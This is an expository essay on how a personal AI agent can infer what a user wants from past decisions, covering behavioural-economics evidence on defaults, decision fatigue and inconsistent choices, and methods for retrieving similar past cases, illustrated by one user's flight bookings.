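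Occam's razor, the principle of picking the simplest theory that fits the evidence, doesn't help choose between the three accounts in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. All three accounts are close to the shortest possible, because a program can build each of them from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. The anti-rational account is almost as short as the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs.

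A realistic account of a person would be much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simpler accounts therefore leads away from the true one. This last claim is a conjecture supported by arguments, and the formal results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

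Mistakes in inferring preferences from choices could be serious. If an agent makes no assumptions about the planner (the process that turns a person's preferences into choices), then whatever the agent does, the result will be at least half as bad as the worst possible case under some reward function it can't rule out.

No company is going to sell an agent that thinks Mara hates her flights, but a milder version of the problem affects booking C. Avoiding a stop may have been worth less than $60 to her on that trip, or it may have been worth $110 and she chooses badly at 1 a.m. Both explanations fit the booking, and both could predict that she would do the same the next time she booked a flight at that hour, so more late-night bookings wouldn't show which is right. Daytime bookings would help only if the agent assumed that her tastes don't change with the time of day and that she chooses better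 during the day.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort *normative*, because they concern what counts as choosing well. People constantly make them about each other, and often agree. An agent can also ask Mara, but her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and the agent has to assume, usually sensibly, that she is sincere and knows what she wants. The result shows that agents need such assumptions to learn what people want, not that they can't learn it. Methods that try to estimate a person's errors and wants together also have to build in assumptions.

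Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that choices alone can never show which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data on people who never make mistakes. They recommend adding other evidence, such as measures of happiness.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, apply this worry to software that learns from behaviour. An *inversion problem* arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the data doesn't measure, so someone has to work backwards from the behaviour to that state. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew knows how long sound takes to come back, but needs physics, including the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, to turn those times into distances. They think a list of purchases often only seems easier to interpret than a list of echoes.

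Their main example is a fictional smart pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more. Its manufacturer only wants the owner to enjoy the product. In many ways the pantry is a success. The owner never runs out of milk, and some of the unfamiliar foods it orders turn out to be delicious. But the owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more and more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

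The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat the Doritos it orders. Another year of data might improve its predictions, but it wouldn't show that the owner would rather stop eating them.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show when consumption is a good guide to what someone wants. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host has to decide whether to refill it, which would be easy if the bowl had held salad. Their model, which is mainly about social media, divides a person into an impulsive side and a side that thinks ahead. After each item, the side that thinks ahead may decide to stop, but with probability *p* the impulsive side continues to the next item anyway.

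Someone who would otherwise stop once they had had enough therefore consumes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which is one unwanted item if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. With salad, *p* is presumably close to zero, so a host who keeps refilling the empty bowl is roughly right about what the guest wants. With chips, the host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest was hungry or just couldn't stop.

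There is some evidence that this happens in real products. An audit of Facebook discussed by Kleinberg and colleagues found that the news feed ranked posts by friends of a different race lower, although users said in a survey that they valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own race. The audit found no such pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the feed's algorithm learning from less considered behaviour, since people scroll almost automatically but think before they add a friend. A laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias supports this explanation.

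They also suggest partial remedies. Software could compare quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end, and be more careful where the two disagree. It could also ask a small sample of people what they regret and apply the answers to similar people. If 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and teenage athletes don't, a pantry could take its owner's age into account. This would be a crude way to treat an individual, but the pantry could at least use it to decide when to ask its owner.

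Conditions at the time of the choice matter too. Fatigue affects radiologists' judgments, but according to Kleinberg and colleagues, the data used to automate those judgments typically leaves out how long the radiologist had been working. A personal agent has a small advantage because Mara's confirmation includes the time, even though the agent may not know how tired she was.

This assumes that there is a better set of preferences to work back to. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, list a richer set of options among the conditions for a considered preference, along with information and self-control. They note that many people complain about online outrage and click on it anyway. The complaint is not necessarily the real preference, nor the click an error.

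*Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, rejects the idea that each person has an inner rational agent whose stable preferences would emerge if their mistakes were removed. Franklin and colleagues raise the related difficulty that some people feel their true preferences show in the more emotional parts of their lives, and a definition that favours calm reflection excludes that view from the start. A holiday is arguably one of those parts, so Mara may not want hers planned around the preferences she shows when filling in expense claims.

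The pantry's owner is an easier case because they had already reached a compromise with themselves to buy a few small bags. Their shopping receipts from before the pantry arrived would have shown this. An agent that copied those old orders would have served them better than the pantry did by watching them eat.

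## How far defaults, fatigue and error shape the log

Economists and psychologists have measured how far real choices depart from what people want. If defaults, tiredness and mistakes change one booking in a hundred, an agent can mostly ignore them, but if they change half, it should rarely rely on the log without asking the user.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions under which people's choices are likely to depart from their real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing, and trade-offs between the present and the future. Most of its evidence comes from American savings and investments, where the stakes are high and the records are good.

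### Defaults

A passive choice is one a person makes by doing nothing. Many American employers offer a retirement savings plan called a 401(k), and often add money to what the employee saves. Some firms ask new employees to sign up (opt-in), while others enrol everyone who doesn't object (opt-out). Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed their default. Six months after joining, 25 to 43 percent of employees were in the plan under opt-in, and 86 to 96 percent under opt-out. Three of the four companies made large contributions, so many people who stayed out were giving up money from their employer.

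Some firms have tried a third arrangement, with no default. New employees at one firm had 30 days to return a form saying yes or no, and about 95 percent did. *Revealed Preferences, Normative Preferences and Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Laibson, 2010) gives typical participation rates after a year of 40 percent under opt-in, 70 percent when employees have to choose, and 90 percent under opt-out.

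These rates allow a rough estimate of how much an enrolment record shows. If they describe the same hundred people, and a default never pushes anyone toward the opposite choice, then 40 people would enrol under any arrangement, 10 would never enrol, and 50 would follow the default. If the firm made them choose, 30 of those 50 would join. At the opt-in firm, 60 people are therefore recorded as not enrolled, though half of them would have said yes if made to choose. At the opt-out firm, 90 people are enrolled, including 20 who would have said no.

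An answer on a compulsory form may not be a considered preference either, and Laibson leaves open which of the rates reflects what employees should want. But procrastination explains part of the gap. In a survey at one company, two-thirds of employees said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none of them did. Some people may also take the default as advice from their employer.

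Retirement saving is probably an extreme case, because it is dull and easy to put off. Still, a personal log contains many defaults, such as subscription renewals, preselected delivery options and 30-minute meetings. Twelve monthly receipts from a music service may record one decision to subscribe and eleven months of putting off cancelling, rather than twelve separate decisions to buy.

Software that learns from such records can mistake a default for a preference. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical algorithms. One learns from employees whose savings come automatically out of future raises, and the other from employees whose savings reduce their current pay. The first would infer that people prefer to save a lot, and the second that they prefer to save little.

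### Complexity, inexperience, marketing and impatience

Complexity makes people put off decisions, favour simpler options and make mistakes. Beshears and colleagues cite a study in which participation in savings plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu. When two firms let employees join by accepting one ready-made combination of savings rate and investments, participation rose by 10 to 22 points, although all the old options remained available.

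Inexperienced people make mistakes that they later learn to avoid. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had their cards for at least four years. After paying a fee, such as one for a late payment, a customer is a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Later records would show that most new customers were not choosing to pay these fees for the convenience of settling the bill late, as an agent might assume.

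Marketing is harder to judge. Funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, are nearly identical investments, yet some charge about ten times as much as others. Better customer service doesn't explain the difference, and Beshears and colleagues attribute part of it to marketing. They are less sure about someone who prefers Pepsi in a blind tasting but buys Coke, since that person may enjoy the brand as well as the drink.

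A person's preference can reverse as the time to act approaches. In a common model, people count everything that happens after today at only a fraction, β, of its value. Suppose β is ½, and a gym visit takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of benefit the day after. A week ahead, both are halved, so the visit is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, and the person plans to go. On the day, the effort counts in full, so the visit is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and they stay at home.

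This would explain why a man joins a gym every January and stops going by March. It also means different parts of a log can reflect different sides of the same person. A calendar mostly contains plans, while a receipt for a takeaway at 9 p.m. is closer to a record of an impulse. Morewedge and colleagues mention a similar split among Netflix users, who tend to put highbrow films on their watch lists and then stream something else.

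### Decision fatigue

Mara bought her one-stop ticket in booking C at 1 a.m., so tiredness may have influenced her choice. Psychologists use the term *decision fatigue* for the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse.

The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour began each session at about 65 percent, fell to nearly zero and returned to about that level after the break. The decline remained when they controlled for the severity of the crime, the time served, previous sentences and rehabilitation plans. They suggested that tired judges fall back on refusal, which leaves things as they are. Refusals were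 also quicker and had shorter written verdicts, averaging 47 words against 90 for approvals.

Critics questioned whether the order of the cases was random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and reported that prisoners without lawyers usually go last in a session and are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persists after controlling for legal representation. But Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that they didn't say whether the decline is still as large.

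Glöckner also showed that the pattern could arise without fatigue. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and a judge who wants lunch may avoid starting a case that looks long. With five minutes left, 46 percent of unfavourable cases would still fit into the session, but only 12 percent of favourable ones. The longer cases then move to the start of the next session and raise the share of favourable rulings there. When Glöckner simulated a judge who works this way and never tires, favourable rulings declined in a similar shape and by a similar amount to the observed decline. The main version of this explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges don't see its details in advance.

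The original effect is also suspiciously large. Glöckner calculated that a fall from 65 to 5 percent corresponds to a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories tested the underlying idea of mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) is a newer study with a much better design. It examined calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and stick more closely to their usual rating for each type of complaint.

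Morning and afternoon shifts overlap, which allowed a fair comparison between tired and fresh nurses answering calls from the same queue. Nurses near the end of the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those starting the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Across 9,648 calls, the tired nurses' urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a plausible upper limit of about 0.1. A second test compared 3,794 calls just before and after breaks, and the small difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction. The results for usual ratings were similar. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as they were if it had the predicted effect.

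The same advice line also shows how easily other causes can be mistaken for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15 percent of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21 percent at around midnight. Without the comparison between shifts, this would look like decision fatigue. Andersson and colleagues think it more likely that different patients call at night, partly because clinics are closed. The same doubt applies to findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics or opioids later in the day, which *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites as evidence of fatigue.

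Some studies that found decision fatigue are harder to dismiss. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports it among a bank's credit officers, whose software in effect assigned cases at random. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb when they issued many forecasts in a day, though those days may also have had a lot of difficult news.

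The case for a large effect on decisions in general is now weak. A small effect, or one limited to certain kinds of work, remains possible.

The research also doesn't address Mara's situation very directly. A nurse at the end of a morning shift has made many decisions but isn't necessarily short of sleep, while Mara at 1 a.m. may have been short of sleep without having made many decisions. An agent shouldn't discard booking C because of the time alone. Her missed connection is a better reason to doubt it. Even if she regularly bought cheaper flights at night, the agent should check whether she books different kinds of trip then, just as the nurses' callers may have had different complaints at different points in a shift.

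### Inconsistent shoppers

No single value for avoiding a stop fit all of Mara's bookings, and real purchase histories are rarely consistent either. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, examined two years of food purchases by 494 American households. In 395 of them, at least one choice of basket contradicted another, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

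That makes 80 percent of households inconsistent, but it doesn't show how much the inconsistency cost them. Echenique and colleagues measured the cost by imagining a trader who exploits each contradiction. Suppose that in January apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper buys four apples and one pear for $9. In February the prices swap, and the shopper buys one apple and four pears, again for $9. Each basket would have cost $6 in the other month. A trader who bought each basket when it was cheap and sold it to the shopper when it was expensive would make $6, or a third of the $18 the shopper spent.

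For the real households, the typical figure was about 6 percent of spending, or $12.80 in an average month. Each household's record contained only about three contradictions on average, among 325 possible pairs of four-week periods. Echenique and colleagues couldn't rule out that errors in the price data, mainly from coupons, explained all of them. Mara's wasted 3.5 percent comes from a slightly different calculation, but it looks unremarkable beside these figures.

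A low cost is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because random purchases can also look consistent. When Echenique and colleagues simulated 494 households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four broke the consistency rules.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, used a more sensitive test. They tracked how 1,055 supermarket shoppers in southern China divided their spending between meat and vegetables over 24 months. Only 15.5 percent had no violations of consistency, though on average a budget cut of about 5 percent would have removed the violations. They then shuffled each shopper's monthly splits among the months thousands of times. Only 23 percent of shoppers were clearly more consistent than their own shuffled records. When the same people divided tokens between two risky accounts in an experiment, 77 percent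 passed the equivalent test.

Shoppers who were consistent in the experiment were no more likely to be consistent in the supermarket. An agent therefore can't use the consistency of Mara's grocery choices to decide how far to trust her flight bookings.

These tests also miss any mistake that a person makes every time. Someone who always buys the most expensive index fund can pass perfectly.

### The same question on another day

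A person given the same options and information may decide differently on Thursday than on Tuesday. When the reasons for the difference are irrelevant to the decision, this variation is called *occasion noise*. It differs from disagreement between people. Some of the Swedish nurses gave the top urgency rating far more often than others, but this could reflect their shifts or stable differences in approach.

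The order in which people see information is one irrelevant influence on their decisions. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) gave 1,023 people in five experiments pairs of life-or-death legal cases. In each pair, people generally approved of the proposed decision in one case and disapproved of it in the other. They judged the cases differently depending on which came first. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes a similar effect among professionals, in a study where doctors' diagnostic judgments depended on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first, even though all of them eventually had both.

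These experiments show that irrelevant details can change decisions, but they don't measure how often a doctor would contradict their own earlier diagnosis. Measuring that would require giving the same doctor the same case twice, far enough apart that they didn't remember it, and ordinary logs rarely contain such repeats.

Occasion noise could still explain booking C without fatigue or a false belief. Suppose avoiding a stop is worth $100 to Mara on average, but on a given day is equally likely to be worth anything from $40 to $160. She would then turn down a nonstop that costs $60 more about one time in six. An agent that assumes every odd booking has a special reason will sometimes infer one that doesn't exist.

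### How quickly preferences change

An accurate record can also go out of date. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* gives the example of an enthusiastic meat-eater who comes to love salad and despise meat, and notes that people may not anticipate such changes.

Over a year or two, grocery preferences seem fairly stable. Chen and colleagues tested whether a single set of preferences could explain purchases from two periods, using random divisions of the same records as a comparison. They found no reliable difference between 2019 and 2020, even though the pandemic began in between. They did find differences between spring and both autumn and winter, between mealtimes and other hours, and between discounted and full-price purchases, but these added at most about half a percent of the budget to the measured inconsistency. The spring difference may reflect fresher vegetables rather than a change in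 taste. Echenique and colleagues looked for a seasonal effect in ice cream and found none.

Longer gaps between records may matter more, but the evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues also had four years of records for 938 shoppers. When they combined 2018 with 2019, 30 percent of shoppers passed the shuffling test, but 18 percent passed when they combined 2018 with 2021. The other pairs of years gave 22 to 25 percent, with no clear trend.

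How people buy meat and vegetables is a poor guide to how they choose holidays. Neither supermarket study compared shoppers before and after a birth, a divorce or a new job, which is when an agent has most reason to expect old records to be misleading. Averages across a thousand shoppers can also stay stable even if a few of them change completely.

Stable behaviour can also come from habit. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, they used Facebook 22 percent less and reported greater well-being, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habitual. An agent that followed their long, consistent record of use would have restored the old routine when the four weeks ended.

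### Random error and systematic distortion

Beshears and colleagues distinguish errors that average out to about zero from errors that lean in one direction. Their example of the second kind is employees who put their retirement savings into their employer's shares, which workers in surveys wrongly rate as less risky than a diversified fund. They meant averages across many people, but the distinction also applies to many records of one person.

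Suppose again that Mara's value for avoiding a stop varies from day to day between $40 and $160, with an average of $100. If an agent could observe that value at each booking, the average of four observations would typically be off by about $17, and the average of a hundred by about $3.50. Suppose also that booking sites show the fare in large type and the travel time in small type, and that this makes her undervalue the nonstop by $30 every time. A hundred observations would then give a precise estimate of the wrong value, about $70.

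In practice the agent sees only which flight Mara bought, so even random errors affect the record it works from. Suppose she should take the nonstop on all of 20 trips but chooses wrongly one time in ten. Her log will show about 18 nonstops and two one-stops. An agent that follows the majority will book the right flight, but one that copies the proportions will book her a layover on about one trip in ten. Averaging out errors also requires separate decisions, and the twelve receipts from the music service may reflect only a single decision.

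| Cause | Likely effect on the log | Would more records of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Repeats whatever a company preselected | No |
| Complexity | Adds random mistakes and favours simple options | Only with the random mistakes |
| Limited experience | Makes early choices worse than later ones | Yes, if the person gets feedback and the agent favours later records |
| Marketing | Favours heavily promoted brands | No |
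| Choices over time | Favours immediate rewards in purchases and good intentions in plans | No |
| Decision fatigue | Probably small, perhaps favouring the easy option | Only if the person also decides when rested |
| Occasion noise | Scatters choices around the usual one | Yes |
| Changed preferences | Makes old records point to old tastes | Only new ones |

The same cause can produce random errors in one person's log and systematic errors in another's. If Mara occasionally books a flight late at night, any effect of tiredness will be limited to a few of her many entries. For a nurse who works evenings and books every holiday at 1 a.m., any such distortion would appear in every booking.

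## Retrieving similar past decisions

A distorted record misleads an agent only if the agent retrieves it. A log may hold thousands of decisions, and an agent will usually consult only a few of them for any new one. The search for those few has five steps:

1. Describe the new decision.
2. Filter the library by type, for example to flights.
3. Score how similar each remaining record is to the description.
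4. Rank the records by score.
5. Choose how many of the top records to use.

The description in step 1 can bias everything after it. Mara's confirmation emails mention only the flight she bought. If her agent searches them for "nonstop, $420", bookings B and D will probably rank highest, and she will look like someone who always pays for nonstops. The agent should describe the situation and both options, then compare that description with the same fields in each record, ignoring which option she chose.

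Filters exclude records that only seem relevant, such as a receipt for flight socks, but they also leave fewer records to retrieve. A filter for flights keeps all four of Mara's bookings, while a filter for holidays would drop booking A if the trip's purpose is recorded.

### Scoring and voting

Keyword search, the simplest way to score text, looks for words that two texts share and usually gives rare words more weight. It is good at finding an order number or a hotel name, but it can miss a record that says "direct" when the agent searches for "nonstop".

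Embeddings handle synonyms better. The usual measure of how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are is their *cosine similarity*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

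Some systems also favour recent records. One method multiplies the similarity by ½ raised to the power *t*/*h*, where *t* is the record's age and *h* is a half-life the designer picks. With a half-life of two years, a four-year-old booking with a similarity of 0.8 counts as only 0.2. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a variant in which old records of little use fade, while relevant facts about the user grow stronger. Age is only a rough guide to whether a record still applies, since a new job could make last month's bookings obsolete.

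Once the agent has its scores, it can pass the top cases to a language model or let them vote. In a *similarity-weighted vote*, each past case supports the option the person chose, with a weight equal to its similarity:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*), summed over the past cases *q* in which the person chose *a*

Here *p* is the new decision and *s*(*p*, *q*) is its similarity to the past case *q*. Suppose Mara's agent gives booking A a similarity of 0.9, B 0.7, C 0.8 and D 0.6. The one-stop gets 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 from A and C, and the nonstop gets 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 from B and D, so the agent buys the one-stop. It would make the same choice if it counted only the one, two or three most similar cases.

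Booking A contributes most to that result, even though her employer's cap had ruled out the nonstop. The vote does not adjust any record for such constraints, and nobody has yet corrected the weights.

### Context packing and searches the agent plans

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. For Gemini 3, the model behind Google's January 2026 launch, the limit is a million *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. According to Venkatachary, a user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google's solution is *context packing*, which selects and combines the relevant information and puts only that into the context window.

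Gemini also plans some of its own searches. When a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, it searches recent emails for the trip and looks for past restaurant reservations that show what the user likes. Multiple searches can find records that a single search would miss. An agent that had found only the confirmation for booking C could search for later messages to the same airline and find Mara's complaint about the missed connection. Venkatachary warns that Gemini doesn't always retrieve everything relevant, so a summary of last month's activities may cover only a fraction of them.

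Gemini can also give a retrieved fact too much influence, which Google calls "tunnel vision". For example, a user who loves coffee shops asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one built around coffee shops. Another user, who has a marathon coming up, asks what socks to buy and gets an answer that covers only running socks. Both facts are correct but have little to do with most of each decision.

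An agent may need only a few good cases. Zhou and colleagues varied how many past cases Memento, a system that answers factual questions by searching the web, retrieved. It scored 72.2 percent with no cases, 77.9 with one, 78.5 with four and 78.1 with thirty-two. Retrieving one case gave most of the benefit, and retrieving more than four didn't help.

### Similar emails about different decisions

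The confirmations for bookings A and C both show that Mara bought a one-stop flight, and they differ mainly in date, route and price. An embedding model would place them close together. But her employer limited her spending on A, while for C she could have bought the nonstop for $60 more.

The embeddings can't reflect the cap, because neither email mentions it. If A's confirmation did include the words "within the $350 travel limit", they would completely change what the booking shows about Mara but might barely change the embedding of a long email.

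The opposite mistake is to overlook a useful precedent because it involves a different kind of purchase. Suppose Mara once paid $40 extra for a direct train on a weekend away. She was spending her own money to save time on a short trip, so that choice is a better guide to the new decision than booking A. But a search by wording might rank it below every flight she has taken.

In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) measured how often embeddings make such mistakes. In their first test, two embedding models searched 117,088 mathematics problems for one that was equivalent to a given problem but worded differently. The collection also contained decoys that kept the wording but changed the mathematics. When the rewording was heaviest, neither model ranked the right problem first in any of 500 searches. One model ranked it in the top ten in 55 percent of searches, and the other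 in 21 percent. In one example, the top result was a copy of the given problem with a single inequality reversed. It had a similarity of 0.860, while the true equivalent ranked fourth with 0.821.

This test is harsher than searching Mara's inbox, which has no deliberately planted decoys. The second test is closer to a precedent library. It used 336 records of an agent doing chores in a simulated home, such as heating something and putting it away. The embedding models had to find the same kind of chore with a different object and a different container. A random pick would have been right 14.1 percent of the time, but the three models were right only 11.0, 8.5 and 6.8 percent of the time. They were matching the objects more than the chores. When records with the same object also counted as correct, the best model scored 75 percent.

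A language model can fix some of this by reordering the top ten results (*reranking*). Rashid and Kellis told three language models to ignore surface details and pick the candidate that used the same technique or procedure. Depending on the model and the test, this closed 5 to 63 percent of the gap between how often the right match ranked first and how often it appeared in the top ten in mathematics, and 43 to 76 percent for the chores. The model that did best on the chores closed only 10 to 18 percent of the gap in mathematics, so results from one kind of record don't reliably predict results from another. Some of the gains in mathematics may also come from famous problems that the models had seen in training, which wouldn't help them with Mara's receipts.

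### Surface and structure in human memory

People make similar mistakes when they try to recall a useful example. Psychologists distinguish *surface similarity*, such as shared characters and objects, from *structural similarity*, where the relations between things match, including what causes what.

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) reports an experiment in which 30 students read 32 short stories. About a week later, they read new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla gives him a few of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

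Some students then read about a country that sells computers to a neighbour after a failed attack and gets a promise of peace in return. This story has the same plot as Karla's but different characters. Others read a story with similar characters but a different plot, in which an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman and is later killed by an arrow fitted with them.

Overall, stories with similar characters reminded the students of the original 78 percent of the time, and stories with the same plot did so 44 percent of the time. But when the students rated how well conclusions from one story would apply to the other, on a scale of 1 to 5, same-plot pairs averaged 4.40 and similar-character pairs 2.80.

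People can understand an example and still fail to recall it when it would help. Gentner and colleagues cite experiments by Gick and Holyoak in which people were asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10 percent of people normally find this solution, compared with about 30 percent of those who had first read a story in which soldiers converge on a fort. With a hint that the story might be relevant, about 75 percent solved the problem.

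To explain such results, Gentner and colleagues proposed a model of memory called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". A quick first stage finds many memories that share content with the current situation, and a slower second stage compares their structure. Embedding search followed by reranking has much the same design and the same weakness. The second stage can't choose Mara's train ticket if the first doesn't return it.

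Surface similarity is still a decent guide in everyday life. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) point out that many remindings are mundane, as when one bicycle reminds someone of another. *The role of surface and structural similarities* discusses the "kind world" hypothesis that most things that look alike also work alike. This is probably true of most routine purchases. The last toothpaste order is a good precedent for the next one, and both contain the word "toothpaste".

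People also seem better at finding structural matches when a situation belongs to a familiar category. In *Bridging the “retrieval gap”*, Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026) asked people what memories came to mind as they read everyday anecdotes, such as one about making up an excuse to avoid an art exhibition. When the combination was unusual, like an excuse and an art exhibition, memories that shared only the structure were more common than those that shared only the surface details. Two of the same researchers also reviewed around a hundred studies, as described in AlphaGalileo's *Content or form?*, and found that people rely more on structure when they can use a familiar category, such as excuses or superstitions, and more on surface details when they can't.

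A precedent library could apply this idea by giving each record a category such as "paid more to save time" or "spent someone else's budget". Mara's direct train would then share a category with booking B, even if the two receipts were worded differently.

### Retrieval that requires reasoning

Computer scientists have begun to test search systems on problems of this kind. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding documents whose relevance depends on inference and not just on similar meaning. For example, if someone asks whether boiled seawater is safe to drink, the useful page explains what happens to dissolved salt when water boils. In one type of test problem, called analogical, the query and the document share a method of solution. Legal precedent search is similar, because two cases can depend on the same principle despite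 very different facts.

BRIGHT is an influential retrieval test with 1,384 queries. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) explains how BRIGHT's creators built the part based on StackExchange questions. They followed the links in good answers to find pages that the answers relied on. They then used Google to find pages on the same topic that didn't meet the questioner's need, and mixed the two sets of pages. According to the *CRE-T1 Preview Technical Report* (2026), some embedding models that lead the standard rankings do much worse on BRIGHT.

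Wei and colleagues describe several remedies besides reranking. A language model can rewrite the query to specify what to look for, or break it into smaller searches. It can also add notes to each document in advance about the questions it might help answer. When Mara's agent saves the train ticket, it could add that the record may be useful for any choice between a faster and a cheaper journey. Adding these notes takes work when the agent stores the record, but makes later searches quicker.

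Another approach is to compare the parts of a record separately. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) has a language model divide product ideas into their purposes, mechanisms and implementations, then compares each part, giving more weight to the core mechanisms. Two of the ideas, for cleaning laundry with less water, sound different because one uses pressurised carbon dioxide and the other uses near-critical water, but both clean clothes with pressurised fluid. StructSim's scores matched expert judgments of structural similarity 31 percent better than those of the best embedding method.

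In Mara's case, the purpose could be a short holiday, the mechanism could be paying extra to avoid a stop, and the implementation could be a particular flight. The direct train would match on purpose and mechanism. But the method can't compare details that a record leaves out, such as the cap in booking A.

### A calendar agent from 1992

An agent can judge two situations similar based on whether its user treats them alike, rather than whether their descriptions have similar meanings. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, built an agent at MIT that learned to answer meeting invitations this way. Whenever the user accepted, declined or asked to reschedule a meeting, the agent stored that action with 32 features of the situation, such as details of the meeting, any clashes and how busy the week was.

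When a new invitation arrived, the agent calculated its distance from each stored situation:

*D* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₃₂*d*₃₂

Each *d* is the distance between the old and new values of one feature, and each *w* is that feature's weight. The agent learned both from the user's behaviour. Two values were close if the user had tended to respond to them the same way, and a feature got a high weight if its value in the new situation had predicted the response well.

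Suppose a user turns down almost every meeting at 8 a.m. or 6 p.m. This agent would learn to treat the two times as similar, although they are ten hours apart, and would weigh the time of day heavily when a new invitation was for either. An ordinary embedding model can't learn this about the user because it has only the text of the invitations.

The agent then took the five closest situations and predicted the action with the most support, with closer cases counting for more. It also calculated how confident it was:

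confidence = (1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) / (*d*₂/*n*₂)) × *N*/5

In this formula, *d*₁ is the distance to the nearest case that supports the prediction, and *n*₁ is the number of such cases among the five. *d*₂ and *n*₂ are the same quantities for cases with a different action, and *N* is the total number of cases. All three counts include only cases within a fixed maximum distance.

If the user accepted four of the five closest invitations, the nearest at distance 2, and declined the other at distance 6, the confidence in accepting is 1 − (2/4)/(6/1), or about 0.92. If the user accepted three, the nearest at distance 4, and declined two, the nearest at distance 5, the confidence is about 0.47.

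The user set two thresholds for this number. The agent suggested a response when the number was above the first threshold, and could point to the past cases behind it. It could respond without asking when the number was above the second, usually higher, threshold. The user could also limit this to meetings that were still some time away, which presumably left time to undo a mistake. When a prediction was wrong, the user could say that the agent had given too much or too little importance to a person or topic, and the agent adjusted its ratings.

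Kozierok and Maes tested the agents on several months of simulated invitations to a professor, her director and six students, most of them based on real people. As the agents gained experience, they made far fewer wrong predictions, and their confidence in the wrong ones stayed low. However, the researchers had chosen each person's responses to fit assigned habits and preferences, so the test couldn't show how an agent would handle the mistakes and odd choices in a real log.

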